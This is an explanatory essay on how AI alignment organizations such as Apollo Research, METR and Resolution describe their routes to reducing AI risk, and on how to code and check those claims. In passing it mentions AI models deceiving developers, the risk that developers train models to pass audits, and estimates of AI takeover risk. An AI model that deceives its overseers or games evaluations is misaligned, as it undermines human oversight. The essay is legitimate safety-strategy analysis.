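# How alignment organizations say their work will reduce AI risk: the common routes and their missing steps

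## What alignment organizations publish about their strategy

### What alignment is and who works on it

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes it as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that current work tends to emphasize behavior. Alignment is a problem because a modern AI model's behavior comes from training on data, not from code that developers write line by line, so developers have to find out after training how the model behaves. Many alignment organizations also work in the related fields of evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do, and control, which means monitoring a finished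 system and intervening when it goes wrong.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do much of this work themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ alignment researchers, who can study models before release and influence how their company trains the next one.

Nonprofits work from outside the AI companies. METR tests models, the Alignment Research Center works on theory, and others train researchers or press for new laws. Many rely on philanthropic grants, which have grown. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit, is its largest AI safety grant so far.

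Some companies, such as Resaro and Dynamo AI, sell testing or safeguards to businesses that use AI. Both had staff among the Singapore contributors.

Governments also run institutes that test models and support research, including Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Japan and South Korea. The British institute's alignment team ran a £30 million program called the Alignment Project. Several of the team's members, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, then helped found Resolution.

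Only a frontier model's developer can change it directly. A nonprofit that discovers a flaw or a government institute that invents a better training method needs the developer to act on it, and even a developer's own research team depends on the executives who decide what to release. Organizations account for this dependence in a few recurring ways: they expect to inform developers' decisions, build methods for developers to adopt, give governments evidence of danger, train researchers or achieve a theoretical breakthrough.

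### Theories of change and logic models

People who evaluate social programs call such an account a theory of change. It explains how someone expects an activity to lead, step by step, to a stated result in the world. The term became popular in the 1990s among planners of complex programs, who wanted to write down their assumptions so others could question them.

The logic model is an older tool that looks similar to a theory of change but serves a different purpose. UNM Evaluation Lab's *Logic Models v. Theories of Change* (2026) describes it as a diagram connecting a program's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are resources such as money and staff, and activities are what the staff do with them. Outputs are the direct products, such as classes held or papers published, and outcomes are the changes that follow.

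Clark and Anderson (2004), in *Theories of Change and Logic Models*, use an after-school program to show how the two differ. A logic model lists the program as an activity and better reading scores as an outcome, perhaps with attendance in between. It does not explain why the program should raise scores or how much attendance is enough. A theory of change specifies that students must attend at least three days a week for at least 60 days, and that the curriculum must focus on literacy and love of reading, for scores to rise. An evaluator can check each condition and, if scores stay flat, find out which one failed. Candid's *Theory of Change or Logic Model* adds that developing a theory of change often includes looking for conditions that might block a step as well as those that allow it.

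Clark and Anderson also observe that funders and grantees use "logic model" and "theory of change" interchangeably, and that grantees suffer when a funder is unsure which one it wants. The two are easy to confuse in alignment work too. A logic model for a team that tests AI models would list a grant, a year of testing, a published report and, finally, safer models. Someone writing a theory of change for the same team would also have to explain who reads the report before the model's release, how bad a result would have to be for that person to delay the release, and why they would accept the drawbacks of a delay.

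### Where organizations write down their strategy

A reader who wants an organization's theory of change usually has to assemble it from several kinds of document, each with its own audience.

Mission pages are the shortest strategy documents that alignment organizations publish. They give the aim and the general kind of work, in wording that has to suit donors, job applicants, journalists and the organization's own board, often for years. Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, a profile of the organization on a jobs site, is similarly brief. It describes a portfolio of research bets "intended to increase a priori confidence in aligned outcomes" and heavy investment in automating research. (A priori confidence here means good reason to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will be safe.) A text of that length has room for what the organization wants and roughly how it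 works, but not for who would use the results or how likely the bets are to pay off.

The post announcing Resolution is much franker. Its founders write that all of their bets could fail and that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. In their view, no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. They concede that by hiring experienced researchers they may worsen a shortage that already holds back other new groups. They chose not to join a developer because "We might need to yell" if the research turns up only obstacles. The founders had to persuade skilled people to leave other jobs, and such readers already know the objections, which probably accounts for some of the candor. They say less about what happens once the research succeeds. They mention changes to post-training, the later stage of training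 in which a developer shapes a model's behavior, and they hope to collaborate with developers where incentives align. They do not explain how a developer would come to prefer their methods to its own.

Research agendas set out technical problems and, often, an order of priority. They are the best source on what researchers consider unsolved but a poor source on who will use a solution, which the writers sometimes leave out deliberately. The Singapore Consensus covers technical safety research and excludes AI policy research, including research on policies that might lead developers to adopt safety methods. Yet its executive summary is unusually clear that technical research depends on this adoption (Casper and Mindermann 2026). It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability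 mechanisms" to make developers adopt them. On child safety, the document calls the science comparatively mature and says the main constraint lies in standardization, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

Annual reports and funding announcements mostly give figures for money raised, people hired, papers published and events held, which are inputs, activities and outputs in a logic model. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a research nonprofit, opens with the funding commitments of 2025 and the expansion of research and field-building that they make possible. Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting the people who do the work. Resolution's announcement of its $160 million grant gives more detail. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and compute needs.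 These conditions are sensible for a new organization, but they concern its growth, and Resolution could meet them in full before any developer had used its work.

In fundraising appeals, organizations go further and argue that the money has done good. Manifund, a platform through which donors pay for charitable projects, published one in 2026 for its regranting program, in which selected individuals choose the grants. Manifund argues that giving is "hits-based", meaning that a few large successes can make up for many failures, so looking at a few successes "can prove the value of our program". One of them is a grant of $143,000 in August 2023 that started Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. As evidence of success, Manifund cites the group's growth and Resolution's later grant of $160 million. This is fair evidence that Manifund's regrantors spotted a group that a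 much larger funder would come to value. It doesn't show whether Timaeus would have found its first money elsewhere, or how Manifund's other grants turned out. The $160 million is also funding for further work, not a measure of what the work has achieved.

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) attributes part of this pattern to the grant system, which rewards researchers who "tell a compelling, concrete, narrative" about what their research will be worth. Dafoe guesses that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written product, such as expertise, credibility, connections and the training of junior researchers. If he is roughly right, applicants give the most detail about the written product, which is the smaller part of the value they offer.

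Staff express themselves more freely in forum comments, interviews and working notes. METR labels the contents of its *Notes* "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation" and sends readers elsewhere for its main research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, argued that even a 1% chance of an AI takeover is more than the world would accept to get AI's benefits sooner. Barnes also warned against a wide gap between the models that developers hold internally and those that have had meaningful oversight. Such remarks show what staff worry about and which situations they are preparing for, but each gives only one person's view at the time. Colleagues may disagree, and the plan may have changed since.

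A mission page and a staff comment from the same organization can differ without anyone being dishonest. Colleagues have to agree on the page, and outsiders will hold the organization to it. An evaluator that needs access to developers' models, and needs officials to trust its neutrality, has good reason not to say on its mission page that it hopes its results will one day justify stopping a release. A staff member answering a skeptical peer on a forum has reason to be more specific, because a vague answer would hurt their credibility. Some documents formally separate contributors' views from their employers'. The Singapore contributors, for instance, took part as individuals and did not necessarily speak for their employers. When a mission page and a staff comment conflict, the page is the better guide to what the organization will defend in public, while the comment is usually closer to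 why its staff expect the work to matter.

### Earlier attempts to sort the field

Donors need to compare these accounts. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone publishes estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a given AI safety charity would reduce the risk of extinction. GiveWell compares charities by cost-effectiveness. Trazzi knew of one earlier series of AI safety charity comparisons, by a writer called Larks, but it ended in 2021 and included no concrete measures of impact.

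A few months earlier, Nottingham (2025), in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, had started such an evaluation, which Manifund might continue. With more than 50 organizations to consider, Nottingham found the usual split between technical and governance work unnatural and grouped them by function instead. "Guarding" work develops checks so that companies build and release AI models only when it is safe. It includes evaluations, audits and advocacy for standards or a pause. "Robustness" work develops the alignment techniques and safety infrastructure that would help models pass such checks, or operate safely without them. Other helpful work counts as "facilitating". Nottingham also separated organizations that plan for superintelligent systems from those that plan for systems more like today's, because methods that work on current models may not work on superintelligent ones.

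Nottingham acknowledged the scheme's weaknesses. It was based on about 20 hours of thought and on whatever an outside donor could easily find online. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, produced work that could plausibly fall into all four quadrants of the diagram. The diagram placed Redwood Research with the groups focused on nearer-term systems, but Redwood was also on the list of 13 nonprofits working on superintelligence, partly because it had published several accounts of how its work might help with superintelligence.

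A more basic limitation of the categories in *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* is that they don't separate work by who must act on it, which anyone testing a theory of change needs to know. An auditor who reports to a developer's safety team and a campaign group that lobbies a legislature both do guarding work, yet they need different people to do different things. One reason Nottingham gives for favoring guarding is the belief that it can reliably get developers to take care of robustness, and that developers can absorb the responsibility well. This is a disputable claim about who will act, but Nottingham uses it to argue for guarding rather than to define the categories.

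Adam Jones started by asking what success would look like. For BlueDot Impact (2025), a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, he read more than 50 published plans, interviewed more than ten researchers and compiled a list of the main paths, which he updated in June 2025. Three of the paths are international. A coalition of well-behaved states could build advanced AI first, and safely; states could agree not to build dangerous systems and enforce the agreement through inspections; or they could deter one another with threats of sabotage. Two are domestic. A responsible company or government project could win the race and use its lead well, or society could harden itself enough to withstand powerful AI. The last two are muddling through with many useful measures at once, and combining several of the other paths.

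The list shows which final outcomes people have planned for, but it is less useful for understanding a particular organization. Jones files the British institute's research agenda under "muddling through" and summarizes its goals as making policymakers aware of risks and promoting best practice in government and among developers and deployers. Making policymakers aware of a risk and getting developers to change their practice are separate steps, and either could fail while the other succeeded. Jones discusses the kinds of people needed to do the work on each path, such as technical researchers for the domestic paths and political experts for deterrence, but does not name who must later respond to that work.

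Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has come closest to supplying the missing part. *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance* (Maas 2022) compares 15 outlooks by their assumptions and their theories of victory, meaning how each expects the problem to be solved. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas 2023) reviews the terms, such as "theory of impact" and "path to impact", that researchers use to connect immediate interventions with eventual goals. Its appendix breaks this connection into parts. A key actor is someone whose decisions will significantly shape the outcome of advanced AI, and a key decision is one that does so and is hard to reverse. A lever is a tool the key actor can use. Everyone else has assets, such as research findings or personal influence, and needs a pathway, which is a way to persuade, induce or require the key actor to choose well. For example,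 a test report is an asset, a briefing to a regulator is a pathway, and the regulator's refusal to allow a release is the key decision.

Dafoe had used a simpler, two-stage version of the same idea in 2020, in which research produces assets and the assets help somebody make an important decision well. Both writers say that someone must act, but neither says who that would be for any given piece of work. Dafoe's examples of possible deciders range from AI researchers and activists to chief executives, generals and heads of state, and the definitions in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* leave the reader to decide who the key actor is.

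*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) is a partial exception. It orders plans by how much institutional support they assume. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company with limited computing power, and under Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The estimated risk of an AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This identifies people who must act, but the plans describe conditions the world might be in, and an outside organization would still have to explain how its own work reaches them.

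When an organization publishes a claim that its work will make AI safer, it is reasonable to ask who has to do what with that work, and whether there is good reason to expect that they will. Dafoe would object to pressing this too hard. He thinks any blueprint for the international control of AI drawn up many years in advance is almost certain to fail, and that preparing people to be ready when the occasion comes is more useful. This is a strong objection to detailed forecasts but a weaker one to asking for the next step, because by Dafoe's own account those people will also need trusted access to whoever holds power at the time. An organization that can't predict a decision may still be able to identify the kind of person who would make it.

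## Sorting claims into routes and finding the missing steps

To sort published strategies by route, a reader first decides which documents to include, then splits each one into claims, labels every claim by who must act and what they must do, and compares the labels with a second reader's. Social scientists call this coding, and they define the labels in a written codebook. After labeling the claims, the reader can look for the steps that each one leaves out.

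### Choosing the documents

The list of organizations and documents should be complete before anyone starts labeling. Otherwise, a reader who suspects that the field neglects theory could stop searching as soon as the documents support that view. The list should follow a rule that someone else could apply, such as including every nonprofit that received a grant for technical alignment work in the past two years. Taking the same types of document from each organization also helps, because a long fundraising appeal contains more claims than a mission page, and comparing the two would mostly measure length.

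Every document needs a date and a saved copy, because organizations revise their pages. According to a footnote on METR's current About page, earlier versions listed finding and fixing new cybersecurity weaknesses as something AI would probably do one day, and AI systems can now do it.

Other revisions can move an organization from one route to another. An older profile, *Alignment Research Center*, describes the Center's work as developing an alignment strategy that "could be adopted in industry today" and would still work on future systems. The Center's site now describes theoretical research on "formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior", meaning mathematically precise accounts of how a network produces its outputs. The older description belongs with methods for developers to adopt, and the newer one belongs with theory. Both labels are right for their dates, but a count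 that mixed old and new pages would not show how organizations were distributed across the routes at any one time.

### Splitting and labeling the claims

A claim is one statement that an activity will lead to a safety benefit, so a description of the activity alone does not count. For example, MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, says on its site that it runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London and offers mentors, housing and computing power. Its only claim here is the statement it adds about its purpose, which is to help grow the next generation of researchers who can address the challenges of increasingly capable AI.

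A sentence can also contain several claims. METR publishes its research "so that the public, governments, and companies can make informed decisions". This counts as three claims because a company can delay a release, a government can pass a law, and the public can do neither directly. A new claim starts whenever the intended user or the required action changes. A claim that an organization repeats within one document counts once.

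The label then records the intended user and the required action. Research topics make poor labels because people pursue the same topic for different reasons. *Impact stories for model internals*, which an organizer wrote for a 2023 researchers' workshop, lists 11 ways that studying the internal workings of AI models might reduce risk. One is auditing, where a developer might throw out a model after finding something worrying inside it. Another is model editing, which would give developers a new way to change a model's behavior. A third is communicating risk by showing outsiders how little anyone understands these systems. These belong to three different routes, although the researchers might use much the same techniques. The organizer had also found that single items in earlier lists sometimes mixed several distinct ideas, a problem that careful splitting is meant to solve.

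Evaluators of social programs have another reason to label by user. *Theory-Based Evaluation* (Rogers, 2007) revisits a 1997 chapter in which the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss separated a program's activities from the mechanism that produces change. Weiss argued that when contraceptive counseling reduces pregnancies, the counseling is the activity, and the mechanism might be the knowledge women gain, greater confidence in their relationships, or a weaker taboo against family planning. For an alignment organization, publishing a test result is the activity, and the mechanism is whatever a safety team or a minister does after reading it.

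The codebook needs rules for some borderline cases. A claim belongs under informing developers' decisions if a developer has to make a decision about a particular model, and under adoption if the developer has to use something regularly in its own training, testing or monitoring. Persuading officials that a risk is real counts as warning evidence, while helping them draft a regulation counts as rule-writing. Readers should base their labels on what the document states, including in its other sections, and not on what they already know about the organization. If the document names no user, they should choose "user not stated", because a guess would hide a gap that the exercise is meant to find.

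### Checking the labels with a second reader

One person's labels may reflect habits that nobody else shares, so a second reader should label a sample of the same claims using only the codebook. The two readers must not discuss the sample until both have finished labeling it. *Inter-Rater Reliability*, a lesson on qualitative analysis, explains that a measure of agreement means nothing if the readers reached their labels by consensus.

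The simplest measure is the share of claims on which they agree, but some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers decide whether the label "inform developers' decisions" applies to each of 100 claims. Both say yes to 30 claims and both say no to 50. They disagree on the other 20, where each reader says yes to 10 that the other says no to. Their agreement is (30 + 50) / 100 = 0.80.

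Each reader said yes 40 times and no 60 times. If they had answered at random at these rates, they would both have said yes with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and both said no with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so chance agreement is 0.52. Their observed agreement was 0.80, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58. This means the readers achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

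Verbal grades are little help in interpreting such a number. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, sets out two common scales, and 0.58 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's but "weak" on McHugh's. Landis and Koch themselves called their grades arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*. The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* recommends aiming for 0.80 and accepting 0.75 for particularly difficult schemes. The two readers fall short of both. To reach 0.80 while each still used the label 40 times, they would need to agree on just over 90 of the 100 claims, which means halving their disagreements.

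The direction of the disagreements shows where to start. In the example they split evenly, so neither reader applies the label more often than the other, and the definition is probably unclear. If all 20 had gone the same way, one reader would probably be using a broader definition. Kappa is also less trustworthy when disagreements are one-sided, because it can rise even though the readers agree no more often. In an example from *Achieving Reliability*, two coders agree on 46 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.19 when their disagreements are balanced and 0.26 when the disagreements all go the same way, while Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, stays at 0.19.

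After revising the definitions, the readers should test them on new claims, because they would remember the answers for the old ones. Two to four rounds are normal. *Achieving Reliability* advises using at least 10% of the material for the final check, or up to 25% if there is little of it, and bringing in someone who had no part in writing the codebook. Halpin, in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, recommends deciding in advance how to resolve disagreements and recording every change to the codebook. If agreement on a label stays low after several rounds, it is better to merge the label with a neighboring one or report its count as uncertain. The documents may be the cause, since readers agree much more easily on an intended user that an organization names than on one it only implies.

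Kappa can be low for a rare label even when two readers agree on almost every claim. Suppose each reader applies a label to 4 of 100 claims, and they have 2 of those in common. They agree on 96 claims, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 92, so kappa is only 0.48. For such a label, the raw counts are more informative than kappa, and both readers should label the whole set instead of a sample. A high kappa shows only that the readers applied the definitions in the same way, and they may both have misunderstood what an organization meant.

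### Apollo Research's 2023 statement

Apollo Research tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are deceiving their developers. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) is good practice material because it is far more explicit than a mission page. It is best read as a historical document, since Apollo warned at the time that its views could change and announced in 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation.

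Apollo proposed five kinds of audit, covering the AI system, the design of its training, the plans for its release, its security, and the institutions that build and regulate it. The most developed claims are about evaluating the AI system.

Apollo's most direct claim was that evaluations would identify misaligned or dangerous systems, and so reduce the risk that these systems "would be given affordances" to do damage. (Affordances are opportunities to affect the world, such as internet access or public release.) Apollo doesn't say here who would give or withhold them. Later in the statement, it says that developers ultimately decide whether to follow an auditor's advice, so the claim goes under "inform developers' decisions".

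Apollo also claimed that evaluations would allow repeated attempts at alignment. Researchers could catch a failure during training, change their technique and try again. Without evaluations, a developer might unknowingly release a misaligned model, and its first attempt at aligning a dangerous system would have to succeed. Under the codebook's rule about regular use, this claim belongs with methods for developers to adopt, because it depends on developers testing throughout training and using the results to improve their techniques. A second reader might choose the same label as before, because each detected failure leads to a decision.

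The claim about evidence for governance needs to be split by audience. Apollo expected that demonstrations, for example of a model with superhuman hacking skills, could convince developers, policymakers and the public of how serious the alignment problem was. These groups might then propose regulation that required safety measures or slowed AI progress. The demonstrations are warning evidence for policymakers and the public, while the part about developers is another claim about informing their decisions, although it is unusual to expect developers to propose regulation.

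Two other claims don't fit any of the five main routes. Apollo thought that developers would adopt stronger safety norms if they expected an audit and consequences for failing it. This could happen before any auditor has found anything. Apollo also argued that audits might delay the training or release of models, which would give other safety research more time. For that to work, developers have to wait and researchers have to use the delay well.

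The statement also includes smaller claims. Auditors could help regulators design standards, lobby for good regulation, pass safety information between competing developers, and spend any profits on research. Apollo has since given rule-writing more prominence. Its current *Global Policy* page describes its work as supporting governments in "regulating frontier AI systems, and establishing best practices".

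Apollo suggested that effective audits would make AI a less risky investment, attract more money and increase public trust, so that more people could benefit from the technology. This is a claim about spreading AI's benefits rather than about safety. More investment would probably speed up development, while the claim about gaining time depends on slowing it down. Both effects could occur, but Apollo did not say which would be larger.

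Apollo was unusually open about what could go wrong, listing eight limits of auditing and eight assumptions behind its strategy. Developers might train their models to pass the tests or use a good result to deflect scrutiny. Auditors with only a few large customers might go easy on them, as Apollo thought some financial auditors had before the 2008 crisis. Most importantly, the strategy assumes that regulations will require outside audits and action after a worrying result. Apollo conceded that without such action "there is not much point in doing audits". Its claim about detecting dangerous models therefore depends on its claims about governance. The labels separate these claims for counting, but anyone judging the strategy has to consider them together.

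### The routes

The same labels work for other organizations. Palisade Research's fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, provides typical wording for warning evidence, and a MATS advertisement does the same for training researchers. The table lists the five main routes first, then four less common ones that appear in Apollo's statement.

| Route | Intended user | Required action | Typical wording |
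|---|---|---|---|
| Inform developers' decisions | Executives and safety teams at frontier developers | Delay, restrict or change a model because of a finding | "companies can make informed decisions" (METR) |
| Build methods for developers to adopt | Developers' research and engineering teams | Use the method regularly in training, testing or monitoring | "could be adopted in industry today" (*Alignment Research Center*) |
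| Give warning evidence | Legislators, officials and the public | Accept that a risk is real and support measures against it | "inform policymakers and the public" (Palisade Research) |
| Train researchers | Trainees and the organizations that hire them | Take up useful safety work and stay in it | "find and train talented individuals" (MATS) |
| Achieve a theoretical breakthrough | Other researchers, then developers | Turn the theory into a working method and use it | "formal mechanistic explanations" (Alignment Research Center) |
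| Help write rules and standards | Regulators and standards bodies | Adopt the rules and enforce them | "regulating frontier AI systems" (Apollo Research) |
| Strengthen safety norms | Developers' leaders and staff | Act more cautiously because they expect scrutiny | "instill stronger safety norms" (Apollo Research) |
| Gain time | Developers or governments, then safety researchers | Postpone training or release, and use the delay well | "Buying time for safety research" (Apollo Research) |
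| Share information between developers | Competing developers | Respond to common safety problems and race less | "disincentivize race dynamics" (Apollo Research) |

A claim's wording is only a clue to its route. "Inform" appears in claims about both developers and governments, so the label depends on who receives the information. Training and theory are the hardest routes to follow to the end, because the first people to act are usually other researchers, who then need a developer or a government to act on their work.

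### A checklist for missing steps

A plan can identify who must act without showing that they will. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Weiss showed how much a plausible plan can leave out, using the example of a job-training program for disadvantaged young people. Weiss divided the program into 15 small steps. For example, young people must hear about it, sign up, attend regularly and learn the skills; suitable jobs must exist nearby; employers must hire the trainees; and the trainees must stay. Each step sounds reasonable, but many fail in practice. Weiss reported that even the best such programs raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. One in San Diego became famous for a difference of about 6 percent after two years, some of which later faded.

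In *Theory of Change Analysis* (Canadian Journal of Program Evaluation, 2017), the evaluator John Mayne defines a causal link assumption as a condition that almost always has to be met for one step to lead to the next. The assumption is "at risk" if nobody is working to bring it about or if a powerful party would rather it failed. For alignment work, eight such conditions cover most of what can go wrong.

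1. The result is valid. A test has to measure what its designers think it measures, and a method has to work. Apollo conceded that the evaluations of 2023 could at best prove that a dangerous capability was present, never that it was absent.

2. The result reaches the intended user in time to matter. When Mayne reanalyzed an old example of his own, a nutrition program, he noticed that "mothers reached" could mean mothers who had heard of the training, had received an invitation or had attended a session. An organization that has "shared its findings with developers" may be equally vague. Confidentiality can also block a route completely. METR has explained that it did its early pilot work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

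3. The user believes the result and thinks it applies to them. The 1997 chapter that Rogers revisited describes a program that tried to prevent teenage drug use through parents. Even those who attended did not believe that their children's friends used drugs, so they did not monitor the friendships. A developer might similarly accept that a rival's model behaved badly and see no reason to worry about its own.

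4. The result changes a decision. METR's early pilots carried no formal expectation that they would inform decisions about release. Rogers also criticizes health programs that still rely on a discredited theory, that better knowledge changes attitudes and then behavior. When an organization promises only to inform people, it needs some further reason to expect them to act.

5. The user carries out the decision properly. Evaluators distinguish between implementation failure, where people do not do what the plan requires, and theory failure, where they do it and the benefit doesn't follow. If a developer adopts a monitoring tool but runs it on only a small part of a model's activity, a disappointing outcome says little about the tool.

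6. The change survives competition. A developer may drop an expensive safeguard when a rival releases a similar model without one. Apollo expected that if developers could choose their own auditors, they would compete to make audits cheaper, and the audits would become less thorough.

7. The work still applies to stronger models. Apollo's strategy assumed that there would be no sudden jump to systems that could fool every auditing technique at once.

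8. The benefit would not have happened anyway. The developer's own staff might have found the same flaw, or another outside group might have published the same method a month later. Apollo explained why external auditors have better incentives than internal ones, which answers part of this objection. It didn't estimate what other external auditors would have found without it.

For each condition, a reader can note whether the organization gives evidence for it, assumes it, or does not mention it, which makes it an unstated step. Apollo's claim about detecting dangerous models does well by this test. Apollo discussed validity, the power to change decisions, competition and stronger models. It said much less about whether results would reach the right person in time, or how well a developer would carry out its response.

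Some steps are so likely that mentioning them would waste space, so an unstated step is not necessarily weak. Mayne also allows for timing. An at-risk condition in the distant future may matter less because people can still address it later. A new organization can treat such a condition as a gap to close, for instance by asking a developer now what result would lead it to delay a release. If an organization has operated for years, it makes more sense to check what has happened.

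Testing every condition for every claim would take enormous effort. Rogers quotes a critic, Daniel Stufflebeam, who thought that evaluating a program through its theory was usually not feasible to do well. Weiss had already suggested testing just one or two assumptions across many cases, choosing ones that are essential to success, common to many programs and especially doubtful. In alignment work, the assumption that evidence will change a decision meets all three criteria. Weiss warned that practitioners committed to an assumption would not welcome such a test. Funders should welcome it, because they are funding several projects that depend on the same assumption.

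### Multiplying the steps and its traps

Small doubts about individual steps can add up to a large doubt about the whole claim, as some invented numbers show. The first seven conditions on the checklist must all hold for the claim to succeed completely. If each has a 0.9 chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all seven hold is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If each has a 0.8 chance, it is about 0.21. The eighth condition determines how much of the success the organization can take credit for. If there was an even chance that someone else would have achieved the same thing, 0.48 becomes 0.24.

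This arithmetic can easily mislead. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in August 2015. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. By the same reasoning, he would have had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

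Silver's figures went wrong largely because the stages depended on one another. A candidate who has survived four of them is probably stronger than anyone thought, and so more likely to survive the fifth. The steps in alignment claims also depend on one another. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and pass each of the seven steps with probability 0.95, while the other half are careless and pass each with probability 0.65. The average for a single step is 0.8, and multiplying that average across seven steps gives 0.21 again. But a careful developer completes all seven with probability 0.70 and a careless one with probability 0.05, so the overall chance is about 0.37, and multiplying the averages underestimates it by almost half.

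Dependence between steps can also make success less likely. Apollo pointed out that as AI systems become more capable, they may become both riskier and more profitable to release. A developer might then have the most reason to resist the finding that most needs a response. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, such as the probability that the developer delays a release given that it has received the result and believes it. People find such probabilities hard to estimate, and tend not to revise their other expectations enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded.

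Leaving out alternative paths is another common error. A regulator may act on a result that a developer ignored, or a rival may adopt a method that its first intended user rejected. Two independent paths, each with a 0.21 chance of success, give a 0.38 chance that at least one works. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how adding paths can inflate an estimate as easily as adding steps can lower it. Ten paths with a 0.1 chance each give a 0.65 chance that at least one works if they are independent, but if all ten rely on the same test and that test is invalid, they all fail.

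The final figure is also less precise than it looks. Nobody can tell from a strategy document whether a developer will believe a result with probability 0.8 or 0.9, yet the choice between those two values moved the total from 0.21 to 0.48. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. A skeptic who split the seven steps into ten, and still gave each a generous 0.9, would lower the total to 0.35 without learning anything new about the organization. Arbital quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recommending that people avoid this style of reasoning altogether.

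That goes too far if the aim is to compare steps. Multiplying a range of values can show which doubtful step would make the most difference to investigate, even when the total is unreliable. Mayne simply grades the evidence for each causal link as strong, medium or weak, and public documents about alignment rarely give enough evidence for a finer scale.

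## Checking claims to inform AI developers' decisions

Organizations that take this route test a model, or review a developer's argument that a model is safe, and expect the developer to delay, restrict or change the model if the findings are bad. Much of the public evidence about whether this works comes from METR and its dealings with Anthropic.

### METR's theory of change

METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It worries most that humanity could lose control of systems more capable than people, either because decision-makers don't see the danger or because some see it but fail to coordinate. It wants to provide early warnings and ways to verify what developers are doing about risk. In its mission statement, METR doesn't explain what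 a developer would do after a warning.

Beth Barnes supplied some of the missing steps in an online discussion in 2026. Barnes said METR keeps trying to determine how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, and aims to explain rather than persuade. Barnes described three ways this work could help. If political willingness to act rises sharply, METR could help people respond with better information. It could find problems in alignment methods and safeguards that the companies had missed. It could also make companies more likely to disclose incidents in which a model misbehaves, and help people analyze those incidents well.

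Of the benefits Barnes expects from METR, only finding missed problems clearly involves informing developers' decisions. The rest depend mainly on governments and the public, as do METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and its graph of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Judging METR only by whether it changes releases would therefore miss much of what Barnes expects from it. Some critics also doubt the wider strategy. *measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay that uses METR as its example, questions whether measuring AI's general capabilities reduces existential risk as effectively as other strategies would, and proposes that organizations rebalance their work.

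### If-then commitments

METR's early pilots had left open what a developer would do after a bad result. If-then commitments were meant to settle this in advance. If a model reaches a given capability, the developer must apply a given safeguard or stop until it can. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, under the name "responsible scaling policies". It appealed partly because people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on what to do if it did.

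Under the proposal's escape clause, a developer could keep building if it thought that other companies' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted its other options, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's own policy, written in September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, according to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3, for example, required stronger protection against people using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about models that capable.

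OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. By February 2025, a list in METR's *Updates* also included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Lawmakers then adopted part of the idea. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

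### Karnofsky's verdict on the original goals

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, pushed for about a year to change the policy, and led the work on version 3.0. His assessment of what the policies achieved is well informed, but he is also defending his own decision.

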